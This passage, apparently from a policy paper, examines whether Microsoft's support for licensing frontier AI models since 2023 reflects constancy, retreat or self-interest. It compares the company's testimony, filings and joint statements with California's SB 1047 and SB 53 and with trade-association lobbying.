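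### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Critics made the self-interest argument within weeks of the May paper. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that lobbying for a licensing regime "can be seen as regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. They listed Microsoft among the companies that stood to profit most from generative AI and expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. The suspicion has lasted. After Smith called for tougher rules in October 2026, the newsletter The Business Index asked in *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) whether Microsoft was being noble or "quietly building a moat".

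The mechanism behind this argument is called raising rivals' costs. A rule that costs every company money can still benefit a large one if it hurts competitors more. In an invented example, a licence costs $50 million a year in testing, security and legal work, whatever the applicant's size. A company with 100 million subscribers pays 50 cents for each of them, while a company with one million pays $50. The small company has to raise its prices or leave the market. If its departure lets the large company charge each subscriber a dollar more a year, the large company collects an extra $100 million for its $50 million. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes the reward as greater pricing power or a bigger share of the market.

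A large company can benefit from regulation without inventing the danger that prompts it. In a story economists tell about regulation, Baptists campaigned on principle for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers profited from it. R Street argues that sincere campaigners can help the AI industry in a similar way, because focusing legislators' attention on harms gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the rules that follow.

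Guha and colleagues feared that licensing would concentrate the market because established companies can bear the cost more easily. They pointed to the drug industry, where a study of 63 new products found that the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. That figure includes research and development, so it overstates what approval alone would add. They also worried that a sufficiently onerous AI licence would act as a partial ban.

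Microsoft could also gain by renting out data centres. Under its proposal, a frontier developer without a licensed data centre would have to rent space in someone else's. At the hearing, Smith suggested that if Washington had "some qualms" about a country, it could let Nvidia export chips there for use in the data centre of a trusted company that also held an American licence. He had just named Microsoft as an example of American leadership in cloud infrastructure. Under such a rule, a safety licence at home would also help a cloud company sell abroad.

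Microsoft planned to move from a compute threshold to one based on capabilities, a choice that fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that anyone could train a model like Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million. A capability threshold would help the regulator catch dangerous models that were cheap to train. It would also keep small developers inside the licensing regime as their models improved.

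Officials may also depend too heavily on the companies they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, which in AI are mostly the dominant companies. Microsoft's offer to help governments set the threshold is an example, although few others had the necessary data in 2023. The company was well connected. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was also the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This is good evidence that Microsoft had access, but it does not show what the company got from it.

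### Replies to the capture argument

Microsoft's May paper directly answers the landlord argument, because its proposal would let a developer run its own licensed data centre. Smith also told Ossoff that a licence should not be "so hard that only a small number of big companies can get it". Both are evidence against the idea that Microsoft wanted to reserve frontier AI for itself and a few others. They do less to answer the argument about costs, because a start-up would still have to pay for its own data centre.

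The self-interest reading does not easily explain Google's position. Google had a cloud business, its own models and a large legal staff, so licensing should have suited it at least as well as Microsoft. Yet it preferred to leave oversight to existing regulators. The two companies may have differed because Microsoft's partner OpenAI was ahead in 2023 and Google was trying to catch up, but that explanation came after the fact and would need its own evidence.

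The industry's history also helps Microsoft's case a little. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It adds that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage. These are general patterns, though, and Microsoft's request for licensing was unusual.

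Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried instead that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One think-tank economist said the idea of a regulatory barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That seems right for a competitor that trains its own frontier model, since anyone who can pay for the training can probably pay for the licence. The argument is less convincing for a small team that modifies someone else's model, if the law treats the result as a new model.

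A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a subtler explanation, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they pay nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. This fits Microsoft in 2023 fairly well, because the company already reviewed the most capable models with OpenAI before release, and a testing requirement would have made others do something similar.

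Kapoor and Narayanan argue both that governments could not enforce licensing and that licensing would shut out competitors. These claims are in tension, because a rule nobody could enforce would not protect Microsoft much. They are consistent only if honest start-ups would obey the law while malicious developers ignored it. That is quite possible, and it would be a good reason to oppose licensing whatever Microsoft's motives were.

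Benefiting from a rule is also different from capturing a regulator. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Microsoft's proposed licence never became law, so the company at most attempted capture, and even that claim requires showing that the licence would have harmed the public.

Some people with no stake in Microsoft's business wanted licensing too. Hartzog recommended it as a way to make companies prove themselves worthy of trust before they enter a market, although he criticised audits and certifications as half measures. He wanted licensing combined with strong liability rules and duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. A licence on those terms would be much less comfortable for an incumbent than one that mainly required tests. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*,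 which noted that Smith had echoed Altman's call, also argued that licensing alone was too little, especially if it covered only the most capable models.

In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a bill that would have licensed only dominant platforms, including those offering generative AI, once they passed certain levels of monthly users and sales. Guha and colleagues criticised this as a safety measure, because OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. As competition policy, though, the bill would have burdened the largest companies rather than protected them from competition. Microsoft's plan applied to any developer whose model was capable enough, which is easier to defend on safety grounds and would also have reached new competitors.

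The self-interest reading is hard to test because it can explain almost any position. Support for a rule can be read as an attempt to hold back competitors, and opposition as an attempt to avoid a burden. Testing the reading requires stating in advance where Microsoft's interests lie. Those interests have changed since 2023, because Microsoft now trains large models of its own. If commercial advantage drives its policy, its support for licensing models should have weakened as its own models approached the licensing threshold, while its support for licensing data centres should have lasted longer. It should also resist open-ended liability and prefer duties that its compliance staff already know how to meet. The best evidence against the reading would be Microsoft's support for a rule that clearly burdened it more than its competitors.

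### Five points of disagreement

The three readings part on five points, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

1. Whether silence on licensing is withdrawal. A defender of constancy can say that Microsoft never took the proposal back and had no reason to repeat it every year to a Congress that was not going to act. On the retreat reading, the company stopped asking because it no longer wanted to be taken at its word. Substitution is better evidence than silence. If a government asks Microsoft what the law should require of frontier developers, and the answer is a list of lighter duties with no licence on it, then Microsoft has changed its request.

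2. Whether coolness towards state bills counts against a company that wants federal law. It does if Microsoft objects to duties that it proposed itself in 2023. A frontier transparency law requires much less than a licence, so an objection to its content would be hard to reconcile with the May paper. An objection to fifty different versions of it would be consistent, provided that Microsoft also asked Congress for a federal version. On the self-interest reading, the details of a bill should matter more than who passes it, and Microsoft should object most to provisions that expose it to lawsuits or put new duties on its cloud.

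3. Whether Microsoft is responsible for what its trade associations ask for. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts thought that large members had more control over them. If so, Microsoft can't treat their letters as the work of strangers. Someone who believes in retreat or self-interest will suspect that Microsoft leaves its unpopular lobbying to them. That suspicion becomes weaker if the company publicly asks for something stricter.

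4. Whether accepting EU duties counts as advocacy. The AI Act binds Microsoft in Europe whether or not it signs the EU Code, so signing may show only that the company wants a convenient way to comply. It would be advocacy if Microsoft had asked for those duties before they became law, defended them when others wanted to weaken them, or recommended them to Washington. Even a recommendation to Washington would have two explanations. Microsoft might think the duties are right, or it might want American competitors to bear costs that it already pays in Europe.

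5. Whether the 2026 call is as strict as the 2023 one. Phrases such as "safety standards" can describe anything from a voluntary test to a licence, so the comparison has to be made element by element. What matters most is who decides whether a model is safe enough, and whether that body can stop a release. A demand for government sign-off would match what Smith told Ossoff about certifying a future GPT model. It would still fall short of the May paper if it left out advance notice of training runs and licensed data centres. For constancy to hold, most of those pieces should still be there. A strict call in 2026 would not refute the retreat reading if Microsoft had asked for much less in the years between, when legislators had bills in front of them.

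## What Microsoft asked of Washington from 2024 to early 2026

Microsoft backed licensing without reservation in its October 2023 paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit. Over the next two and a half years, it told Washington a good deal about electricity, training and exports. There is no sign that it asked for licensing again, but it did not publicly withdraw its support either. The main evidence on whether its position had changed is a joint statement, an essay, a filing and one Senate hearing.

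### Doubts about testing in early 2024

President Biden's October 2023 order required NIST to write guidance on AI safety, and NIST asked the public for advice. Microsoft (2024) replied on 2 February with a long technical submission under Crampton's name. The company asked for more detailed guidance on red teaming, evaluation and tracing where digital content comes from. It also cited its July 2023 commitments, but in connection with NIST's risk framework and standards for safety evaluations.

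NIST cannot license anyone, so Microsoft had little reason to ask it for a licensing regime. The submission matters because it described weaknesses in testing, and under the 2023 plan a regulator would decide on a model's release largely from test results. Microsoft told NIST that scientists had no widely recognised way to prove that a test measured what it was supposed to measure. A model that had seen a benchmark's questions during training might get a misleadingly high score. In May 2023, Microsoft's main reason for regulating models was that they might develop abilities no one had predicted. It now described the evaluation of such abilities as "currently anecdotal".

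Microsoft also worried about giving every product the same test. It compared a system that summarises sales tables with one that summarises emails. Malicious instructions hidden in the input could manipulate either system, but no single test question would suit both. Microsoft thought people should limit how much they relied on the results until the science of testing improved.

These are reasonable grounds for hesitating over licensing, and they resemble Guha and colleagues' objection that a general-purpose model has no fixed use that a test could simulate. But Microsoft did not treat them as grounds for hesitation, and asked NIST to help improve the tests, which a supporter of licensing would also want.

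### The joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz

On 1 November 2024, Nadella and Smith published *AI for startups*, a joint statement with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in start-ups and had published a "Little Tech" agenda that July, which argued for policies that favour small companies. *AI for startups* gave a general test for when governments should regulate: "Regulation should be implemented only if its benefits outweigh its costs." It said the costs should include unnecessary bureaucratic burdens on start-ups.

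Almost anyone could accept that test, including supporters of licensing, who would say that preventing one engineered pandemic outweighs a heavy compliance burden. But the four executives moved away from the 2023 proposal when they described what AI laws should do. They wanted laws to focus on how people apply and misuse the technology, and in particular on "the risk of bad actors misusing AI". In 2023 Microsoft had argued that this was not enough for the most capable models, because their dangers can appear before anyone has chosen a use for them. A law against misuse applies to the person who uses a model to attack a hospital, while a licence applies to the developer before any attack happens.

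They also wanted developers to be free to choose how they distribute and sell their models. That is hard to reconcile with a licence that could limit a model to "permitted uses", though the line comes from a passage on competition and may have been aimed at dominant platforms as much as at regulators. They asked for a legal framework that protects open-source models, which is hard to combine with the 2023 proposal to require powerful models to run in licensed data centres.

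The joint statement contains no request for a licence, a new regulator or mandatory testing, and no exception for frontier models.

The joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz is much better evidence of Microsoft's position than a trade association's letter, because Microsoft chose both the partner and the subject, and its two most senior spokesmen signed. Microsoft still has a fair defence. A joint statement includes only what both sides will sign, and the executives acknowledged that their companies "might not agree on everything". Andreessen Horowitz was very unlikely to endorse a licensing agency, and the subject was start-ups, few of which train frontier models.

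The statement came out four days before the presidential election, while Biden was in office and his order on safety-test reports was in force. Microsoft's move towards a lighter approach was therefore not prompted by a request from the Trump administration.

### Advice to a new administration

On 3 January 2025, Smith published *The golden opportunity for American AI*, an essay for the incoming administration. His three priorities were building AI infrastructure, teaching Americans to use AI, and selling American AI abroad. He praised Trump's 2019 order on AI and announced that Microsoft would invest about $80 billion in AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States.

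Smith did not ask for a licence, a new regulator or mandatory tests. He wrote that the country "cannot afford to slow its own private sector with heavy-handed regulations", but he was discussing exports, and in the next sentence he asked for a pragmatic policy on export controls. He also praised regulatory cooperation among democracies and hoped that Trump would build on the diplomacy of the previous four years. The essay is therefore weak evidence that Smith had turned against regulation in general. It is better evidence of his priorities, because he was free to choose his subject and left out the legislation that he had described to senators sixteen months earlier as indispensable.

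Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January and soon directed his staff to write an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for suggestions, and the government published 10,068 responses. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the responses, describes a plan to strengthen American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies.

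Axios (2025), which saw Microsoft's summary of its response, reported that the company asked for faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electric grid, training and access to data. Microsoft also asked for support for NIST, better protection against AI fraud, and bills such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing power. After the government released the responses in April, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* gave much the same list and added that Microsoft supported laws against deepfake fraud.

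Neither outlet mentions licensing, a regulator for frontier models or mandatory testing. A reporter would probably have mentioned a request from Microsoft for federal licensing, because it would have stood out among large companies' requests that spring. But a summary this short could easily have omitted a milder statement in favour of testing.

Other companies did bring up testing. Anthropic asked for strong federal capacity to test powerful models for cybersecurity and biological-weapons risks. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) describes OpenAI as wanting a voluntary arrangement in which the government could test new capabilities and companies would get relief from state laws. Neither request amounts to licensing, but both show that a company could raise testing in a reply to this White House.

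The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the government to keep investing in the science of testing advanced models. It called that science "nascent", much as Microsoft had in its submission to NIST a year before. The forum, speaking for all six companies, asked for research rather than rules.

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

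Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to appear before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz. The 2023 hearing had been about oversight of AI, whereas this one was called "Winning the AI Race". *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025) takes up that theme in its first paragraphs.

Smith organised his 2025 written testimony around three priorities: winning the race to innovate, spreading the use of AI at home, and exporting it to allies. A background section described the same three levels as the 2023 paper, where Microsoft had used them to decide which legal duties each company should have. Smith now used them to argue that the government should support companies at every level.

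| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 written testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Licences for operators | Faster permits, a modern grid and half a million new electricians over ten years |
| Frontier models | A licence before release | More money for basic research and access to government data |
| Applications | Existing law, with licences for the riskiest uses | Wider use of AI by business and government, with training |
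| Critical infrastructure | Mandatory safety brakes | No request |
| Role of a federal agency | An independent body to license AI | One lead agency to steer permits for energy projects |
| Other countries | Mutual recognition of safety evaluations | No caps on chip exports, but security standards for data centres |

Smith did not ask for a new AI regulator, pre-release testing or a licence requirement for training or releasing models. The closest he came was to say that governments "as both regulators and leading AI adopters" have critical roles to play, but he did not describe the regulatory role. When he explained why other countries would trust American AI, he assigned companies the responsibility for developing it well. In September 2023 he had told Hawley that he was not asking for trust, because a licence would make it unnecessary.

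Smith's comparisons for AI also changed, from aircraft in 2023 to mainly electricity in 2025. He argued that a country has to work at spreading an invention quickly, since more than 700 million people still have no electricity at home almost 150 years after Edison's light bulb.

One element of Microsoft's 2023 proposal survived in a new form. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could import. Smith wanted to keep the security standards for data centres that receive the chips but remove the caps, which applied to countries including Switzerland, Poland and India. Two months earlier, according to Meyer, Microsoft had asked for more resources to enforce the part of the rule that reserved the most advanced chips for data centres certified by the US government.

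A government certificate for data centres resembles the licence that Microsoft proposed in 2023, but the rule was meant to keep chips away from China and had little to do with how dangerous a model might be. It also suited Microsoft's business. The company said that small operators in Asia and the Middle East were renting out servers without asking who the customers were, and stricter enforcement would push that work towards large, certified providers. On the self-interest reading, Microsoft would be expected to support licensed data centres for longer than licensed models, and in the spring of 2025 it did something close to that. On the constancy reading, the same request shows that Microsoft was still willing to ask a Republican administration for a binding rule.

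Press accounts of the spoken testimony put Smith among the opponents of regulation. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that the four witnesses pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that they urged a "hands-off approach". Both accounts described the four witnesses as a group and singled out Altman for the change since 2023. According to a memo by Tiber Creek Group (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, Smith talked about export controls and changes to the Diffusion Rule when Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked how the government could help spread American technology abroad.

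Only Altman reversed himself openly. In 2023 he had made a licensing agency his "number one" recommendation to the Senate. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* reported his later warning that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Smith had described almost exactly that requirement to Ossoff in 2023.

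Smith's written testimony contains no such reversal. The hearing was a safe moment for Microsoft to withdraw its proposal, since its closest partner was doing the same at the same table and the chairman would have welcomed it. By not raising the subject, Smith avoided offending the committee and kept the option of returning to licensing later. It is hard to say which of these he had in mind, or whether he thought about the old proposal at all.

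Microsoft praised the Action Plan when the White House published it in July. Fred Humphries, the company's top lobbyist, said the plan would speed up infrastructure and help students and workers gain skills (Insurance Journal, 2025). Microsoft declined to comment on a provision about whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, was "unduly" burdening AI innovation.

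### What Microsoft did without a law

Microsoft said little about binding rules in this period, but in February 2025 it published its Frontier Governance Framework, a company policy for its most capable models that it had promised at the Seoul summit the year before. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out cyberattacks; and acting with advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. Staff first run benchmarks to see whether a model is approaching the frontier in any of these. If it is, they test it more deeply, with outside experts where appropriate, and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating calls for stronger security and safeguards before release, and Microsoft says it will pause work on a model if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The framework includes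 the risk assessments from Microsoft's 2023 proposal and much of the testing. But Microsoft's executives make the final decision, and the company can change the policy at any time. The framework does not require Microsoft to notify a regulator or allow anyone outside the company to refuse a release. It also does not apply to careless competitors, who were one of Microsoft's reasons for wanting a law.

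In May 2026 Microsoft signed agreements to involve governments in its testing, one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests frontier models, and another with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before deployment for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Crampton said that testing for national security "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because they have expertise that companies lack. Her argument seems to imply that every frontier developer should have such tests, even those unwilling to. Microsoft's agreement, however, is voluntary and does not give CAISI a veto.

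Smith was more relaxed about the need for law in February 2026, when he said in India that companies know the right thing to do whatever the law says. That is nearly the opposite of the 2023 paper's position that developers' self-restraint should not be relied on, although an executive may believe that his own company knows how to behave and still want a law for those that behave badly. A single remark made abroad is also thin evidence of what Microsoft wanted from Congress. Still, it is an odd remark for an advocate of licensing, since legislators who don't want to act could easily cite it.

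Microsoft took a similar position in writing a month later, when NIST asked how to secure AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest of more than 80 comments, lists Microsoft among those who wanted NIST to extend its existing voluntary frameworks instead of starting a new regime. As in 2024, though, NIST was the wrong agency to ask for a licensing requirement.

### Did Microsoft only answer the questions it was asked?

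Much of this has an innocent explanation. Companies write to governments to get results, and they answer the questions an administration asks. In 2023 senators asked Smith how to control AI, and he talked about licences. In 2025 the White House asked how to strengthen American dominance, and the Commerce Committee asked how to win a race. That September the White House went further and invited companies and others to suggest which federal rules to reform to promote AI (OSTP, 2025). Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) called this a chance to tell the government what not to regulate. A request for a new licensing agency would have failed, and it might have lost Microsoft goodwill that it needed for permits and export rules.

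This explains the Action Plan filing and the May testimony quite well, but not the joint statement, which nobody in government had requested and which appeared under Biden. It only partly explains the January essay, because Smith chose the topics himself, although he was obviously writing for a new president. Even when replying to officials, Microsoft had some choice over what to ask for. It requested new laws against deepfake fraud and tougher enforcement on data centres, so it was willing to ask for rules when it cared enough about them.

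If Microsoft's positions depend on what policymakers ask about, it may have supported licensing in 2023 partly because Blumenthal and Hawley were asking for it. The May 2023 paper is some evidence against this, because Microsoft published it months before the senators released their framework. But when the paper came out, Altman had already proposed licensing to their subcommittee, and Smith knew that Congress was interested.

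On this record, Microsoft stopped asking for licensing without withdrawing the proposal outright, and in November 2024 it put its name to principles that lean against it. This counts against the version of the constancy reading in which Microsoft kept pressing Congress for binding duties on frontier developers, whatever the White House wanted. It gives only limited support to the retreat reading, in which Microsoft backs away from strict rules as they become likely to pass, because such rules were becoming less likely to pass in Washington in 2025.

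The full Action Plan filing could partly settle whether Microsoft retreated from its 2023 licensing proposal. If the filing recommended voluntary testing as the right policy for frontier models, Microsoft had replaced its 2023 request with a weaker one. The case that it retreated would be considerably weaker if the filing supported mandatory testing in a paragraph that reporters skipped. A signed letter from Microsoft asking Congress to pass, amend or drop Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 evaluation bill would be better evidence, because it would show whether the company still wanted a public body to judge frontier models when there was an actual bill to support.

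## Where Microsoft stood on state frontier AI bills

While Congress held hearings, legislators in California and New York wrote frontier AI bills. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Microsoft has no clear public position on any of the three. The most detailed objections linked to the company come from BSA, a software association it belongs to. But Microsoft supported AB 3211, another California bill from 2024, after BSA had opposed an earlier version.

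### How close SB 1047 came to the 2023 proposal

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By June it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The compute threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model at the time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

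Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and send it to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, protect the model from theft, and build a way to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would not have been allowed to release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

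The table compares that version of SB 1047, and the September 2025 text of SB 53, with the 2023 elements.

| 2023 element | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | None; existing state offices take reports and enforce |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; the division could change the first figure from 2027 | 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
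| Notice of training runs | In effect, because the safety plan went to the state before training | None |
| Risk assessments | Required before use or release | Developer follows its own published method and summarises the results |
| Internal and external testing | Developer's tests, plus an outside auditor's certificate from 2028 | Developer says how far it used outside evaluators |
| Licence for models | None, but a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous ones | None |
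| Licensed data centres with customer checks | Customer checks, but no licence | None |
| Monitoring and information sharing | Incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly certification | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Safety brakes for infrastructure | A shutdown capability for the model, wherever it is used | None |

SB 1047 contained some version of most of what Microsoft had asked for, except licences. The committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The closest equivalent to a licence was the auditor's certificate. From 2028, a developer could not have used or released a covered model commercially until a state-accredited auditor had certified that it complied with the law. The auditor, a private firm rather than a public body, could have delayed a launch by refusing to certify.

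The rules for cloud companies were especially close to what Microsoft had proposed in 2023 for companies like itself. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it planned to use the computing power for. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training run.

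SB 1047 was less restrictive of open models than Microsoft's 2023 proposal. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, so the developer could still publish a model's weights if it judged the risk acceptable. Microsoft's condition that powerful models run in licensed data centres would have made that much harder.

But SB 1047 also contained provisions Microsoft had never proposed. Cloud operators and model developers would have had to publish uniform price schedules, a requirement hard to reconcile with a privately negotiated deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Most importantly, it specified penalties and liability, which the 2023 paper had left open. The state attorney general could have sought damages for people harmed, a shutdown, or the deletion of a model's weights. Fines could have reached 10% of the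 cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations, or $50 million and $150 million for a model that cost $500 million. These remedies would have applied only once harm had occurred or was imminent.

Wiener weakened the bill in August. Bensinger (2024), in *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, reported that he removed the new oversight body and the criminal penalties for perjury, partly on advice from Anthropic. The bill kept a state board that could update the threshold and set audit standards, and it replaced the pre-release certificate with yearly audits. The final version would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophic harm, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted after the veto. Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop the new oversight body, and its removal took SB 1047 further from Microsoft's 2023 proposal, which included a new regulator.

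### What Microsoft said about SB 1047

Microsoft wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, but its requests are not publicly known. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) mentions "lengthy letters" from Meta, Microsoft and Google in a passage about the technology giants' vocal opposition to the bill. It quotes objections from Meta and Google but nothing from Microsoft.

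One could reasonably guess that the letter was critical, but without the text one can't tell whether Microsoft wanted SB 1047 amended or defeated, or whether it objected to the liability, the cloud duties or the whole idea of a state law. A company could object to the bill without wanting it defeated. Anthropic wrote with objections that summer, got many of the changes it wanted, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

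Other accounts don't show where Microsoft stood on SB 1047. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists many registered supporters and opponents, but not Microsoft. Bensinger named Google, Meta and OpenAI as critics, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, listed the same three as opponents. Goldman (2024) described "frantic pushback" in July, some of it from companies that had previously called for regulation. That description would fit Microsoft if it opposed the bill, but doesn't show that it did. California's lobbying reports wouldn't settle the question, because they don't show which side a company took.

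GitHub, the software platform that Microsoft owns, hosted a town hall with Wiener where defenders of open-source software attacked the bill. The event is weak evidence of Microsoft's own position, since a company can host a debate without taking a side.

Microsoft's own conduct also came up in the debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told reporters that in 2022 he had seen Microsoft breach safety rules by releasing an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. If his account is right, it would be awkward for Microsoft, which in 2023 had cited its joint safety board with OpenAI as a working example of pre-release review. It would also support Microsoft's argument that year that voluntary restraint was not enough.

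### What BSA objected to

BSA's letters are much more explicit. On 1 April 2024, BSA (2024) asked the state Senate's judiciary committee to rewrite SB 1047 around high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs, housing, credit or insurance. Under its proposal, companies would run risk-management programmes and write impact assessments for those uses. BSA argued that a frontier model might be used in a hospital or to draft an email, and that a rule for the model itself did not account for the difference.

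BSA also called the creation of a new regulator with broad power to issue standards "concerning". It wanted legislators to delete the requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, because a company might still be working out what had happened. It objected that developers would have to certify a model's safety before training it, even though they learn what a model can do by training and testing it. It thought the threat of a perjury charge for a wrong certificate made this requirement worse.

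BSA (2024) wrote again on 11 June, this time to the Assembly's privacy committee. It now called the bill an "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime" and said its requirements far exceeded those of the EU's AI Act. Most of its new points were about making developers responsible for what other companies do. The bill would require a developer to guard against harm from modified versions of its model, even though it might have no control over the people who modified it. BSA wanted the state to encourage good safety practices instead.

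Both letters list Microsoft as a BSA member, and only the June letter lists OpenAI. Neither company signed either one. BSA represents dozens of software companies, many of which mainly build products on other companies' models, so its preference for rules about how AI is used may reflect their interests more than Microsoft's.

If the letters expressed Microsoft's view, they would be strong evidence that it had retreated from its 2023 proposal. BSA rejected the 2023 paper's premise that the most capable models need their own law. It also objected to a new regulator, duties before training and incident reports, all of which have counterparts in Microsoft's proposal. Only BSA's complaint about modified models concerned a problem that Microsoft had not already accepted in some form. BSA did not object to customer checks by cloud operators in either letter.

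BSA was part of a larger campaign against SB 1047. In August, another technology association, CCIA, published a coalition's letter opposing the amended bill (CCIA, 2024). The coalition wrote that the amendments left most of its core concerns unresolved, and it objected to "untenable liability risks" for developers. Liability, the part of SB 1047 that went furthest beyond Microsoft's proposal, therefore remained a main complaint after Wiener had removed the new regulator from the bill.

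### The labelling bill that Microsoft supported

AB 3211 was before the same legislature that summer. It would have required companies that make AI image, video and audio generators to attach data showing where the content came from, and required large online platforms to show that information to users. In April, BSA had opposed an early version as unworkable. After amendments, Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI sent letters supporting the bill, according to TechCrunch, which saw them in August. The bill never got a final vote in the state Senate.

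Microsoft's 2023 paper included labelling, though not as one of the nine elements. Microsoft had also helped found an industry group that develops a technical standard for this kind of data, so it was well prepared to meet the duty.

Microsoft backed AB 3211, a labelling bill, under its own name, although its association, BSA, had criticised an earlier text. Microsoft and BSA may not have disagreed about the final version. Microsoft's support shows that it does not leave all its lobbying in Sacramento to BSA or consider every state AI law a mistake. It sent its supportive letter in the same weeks that legislators were deciding on SB 1047, but there is no sign of a similar letter for that frontier bill.

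### SB 53 and the case for a lighter law

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 resembled arguments from Microsoft and BSA. He objected that a threshold based on size and cost would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, a problem Smith had called a conundrum in 2023. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large system performed them, which was similar to BSA's point about emails. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

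Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for a new plan, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law sets no specific safety standard, and developers can release models without approval.

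SB 53 therefore falls far short of the 2023 proposal. It has a compute threshold and requires some risk assessment and incident reporting, but it doesn't create a new regulator or require notice of training runs, licences, customer checks or safety brakes. Developers have to describe any outside testing, but they don't have to arrange it.

SB 53 required somewhat more when BSA (2025) sent legislators a letter marked "OPPOSE" on 21 August 2025. BSA again called for rules on high-risk uses. It said that publishing detailed safety plans could guide attackers, that the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague to measure, and that outside audits, due to start in 2030, were premature because auditors had no settled standards to apply. It preferred that companies assess themselves. BSA repeated the phrase "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime" from its June 2024 letter, although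 SB 53 neither created a new regulator nor banned the release of dangerous models.

In early September, legislators addressed several of these objections. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. BSA had complained that a clerical error giving an employee brief access to a model's weights would count as a reportable incident. Under the new text, unauthorised access counts only if it leads to death or injury. The committee still listed BSA as an opponent on 11 September, but warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

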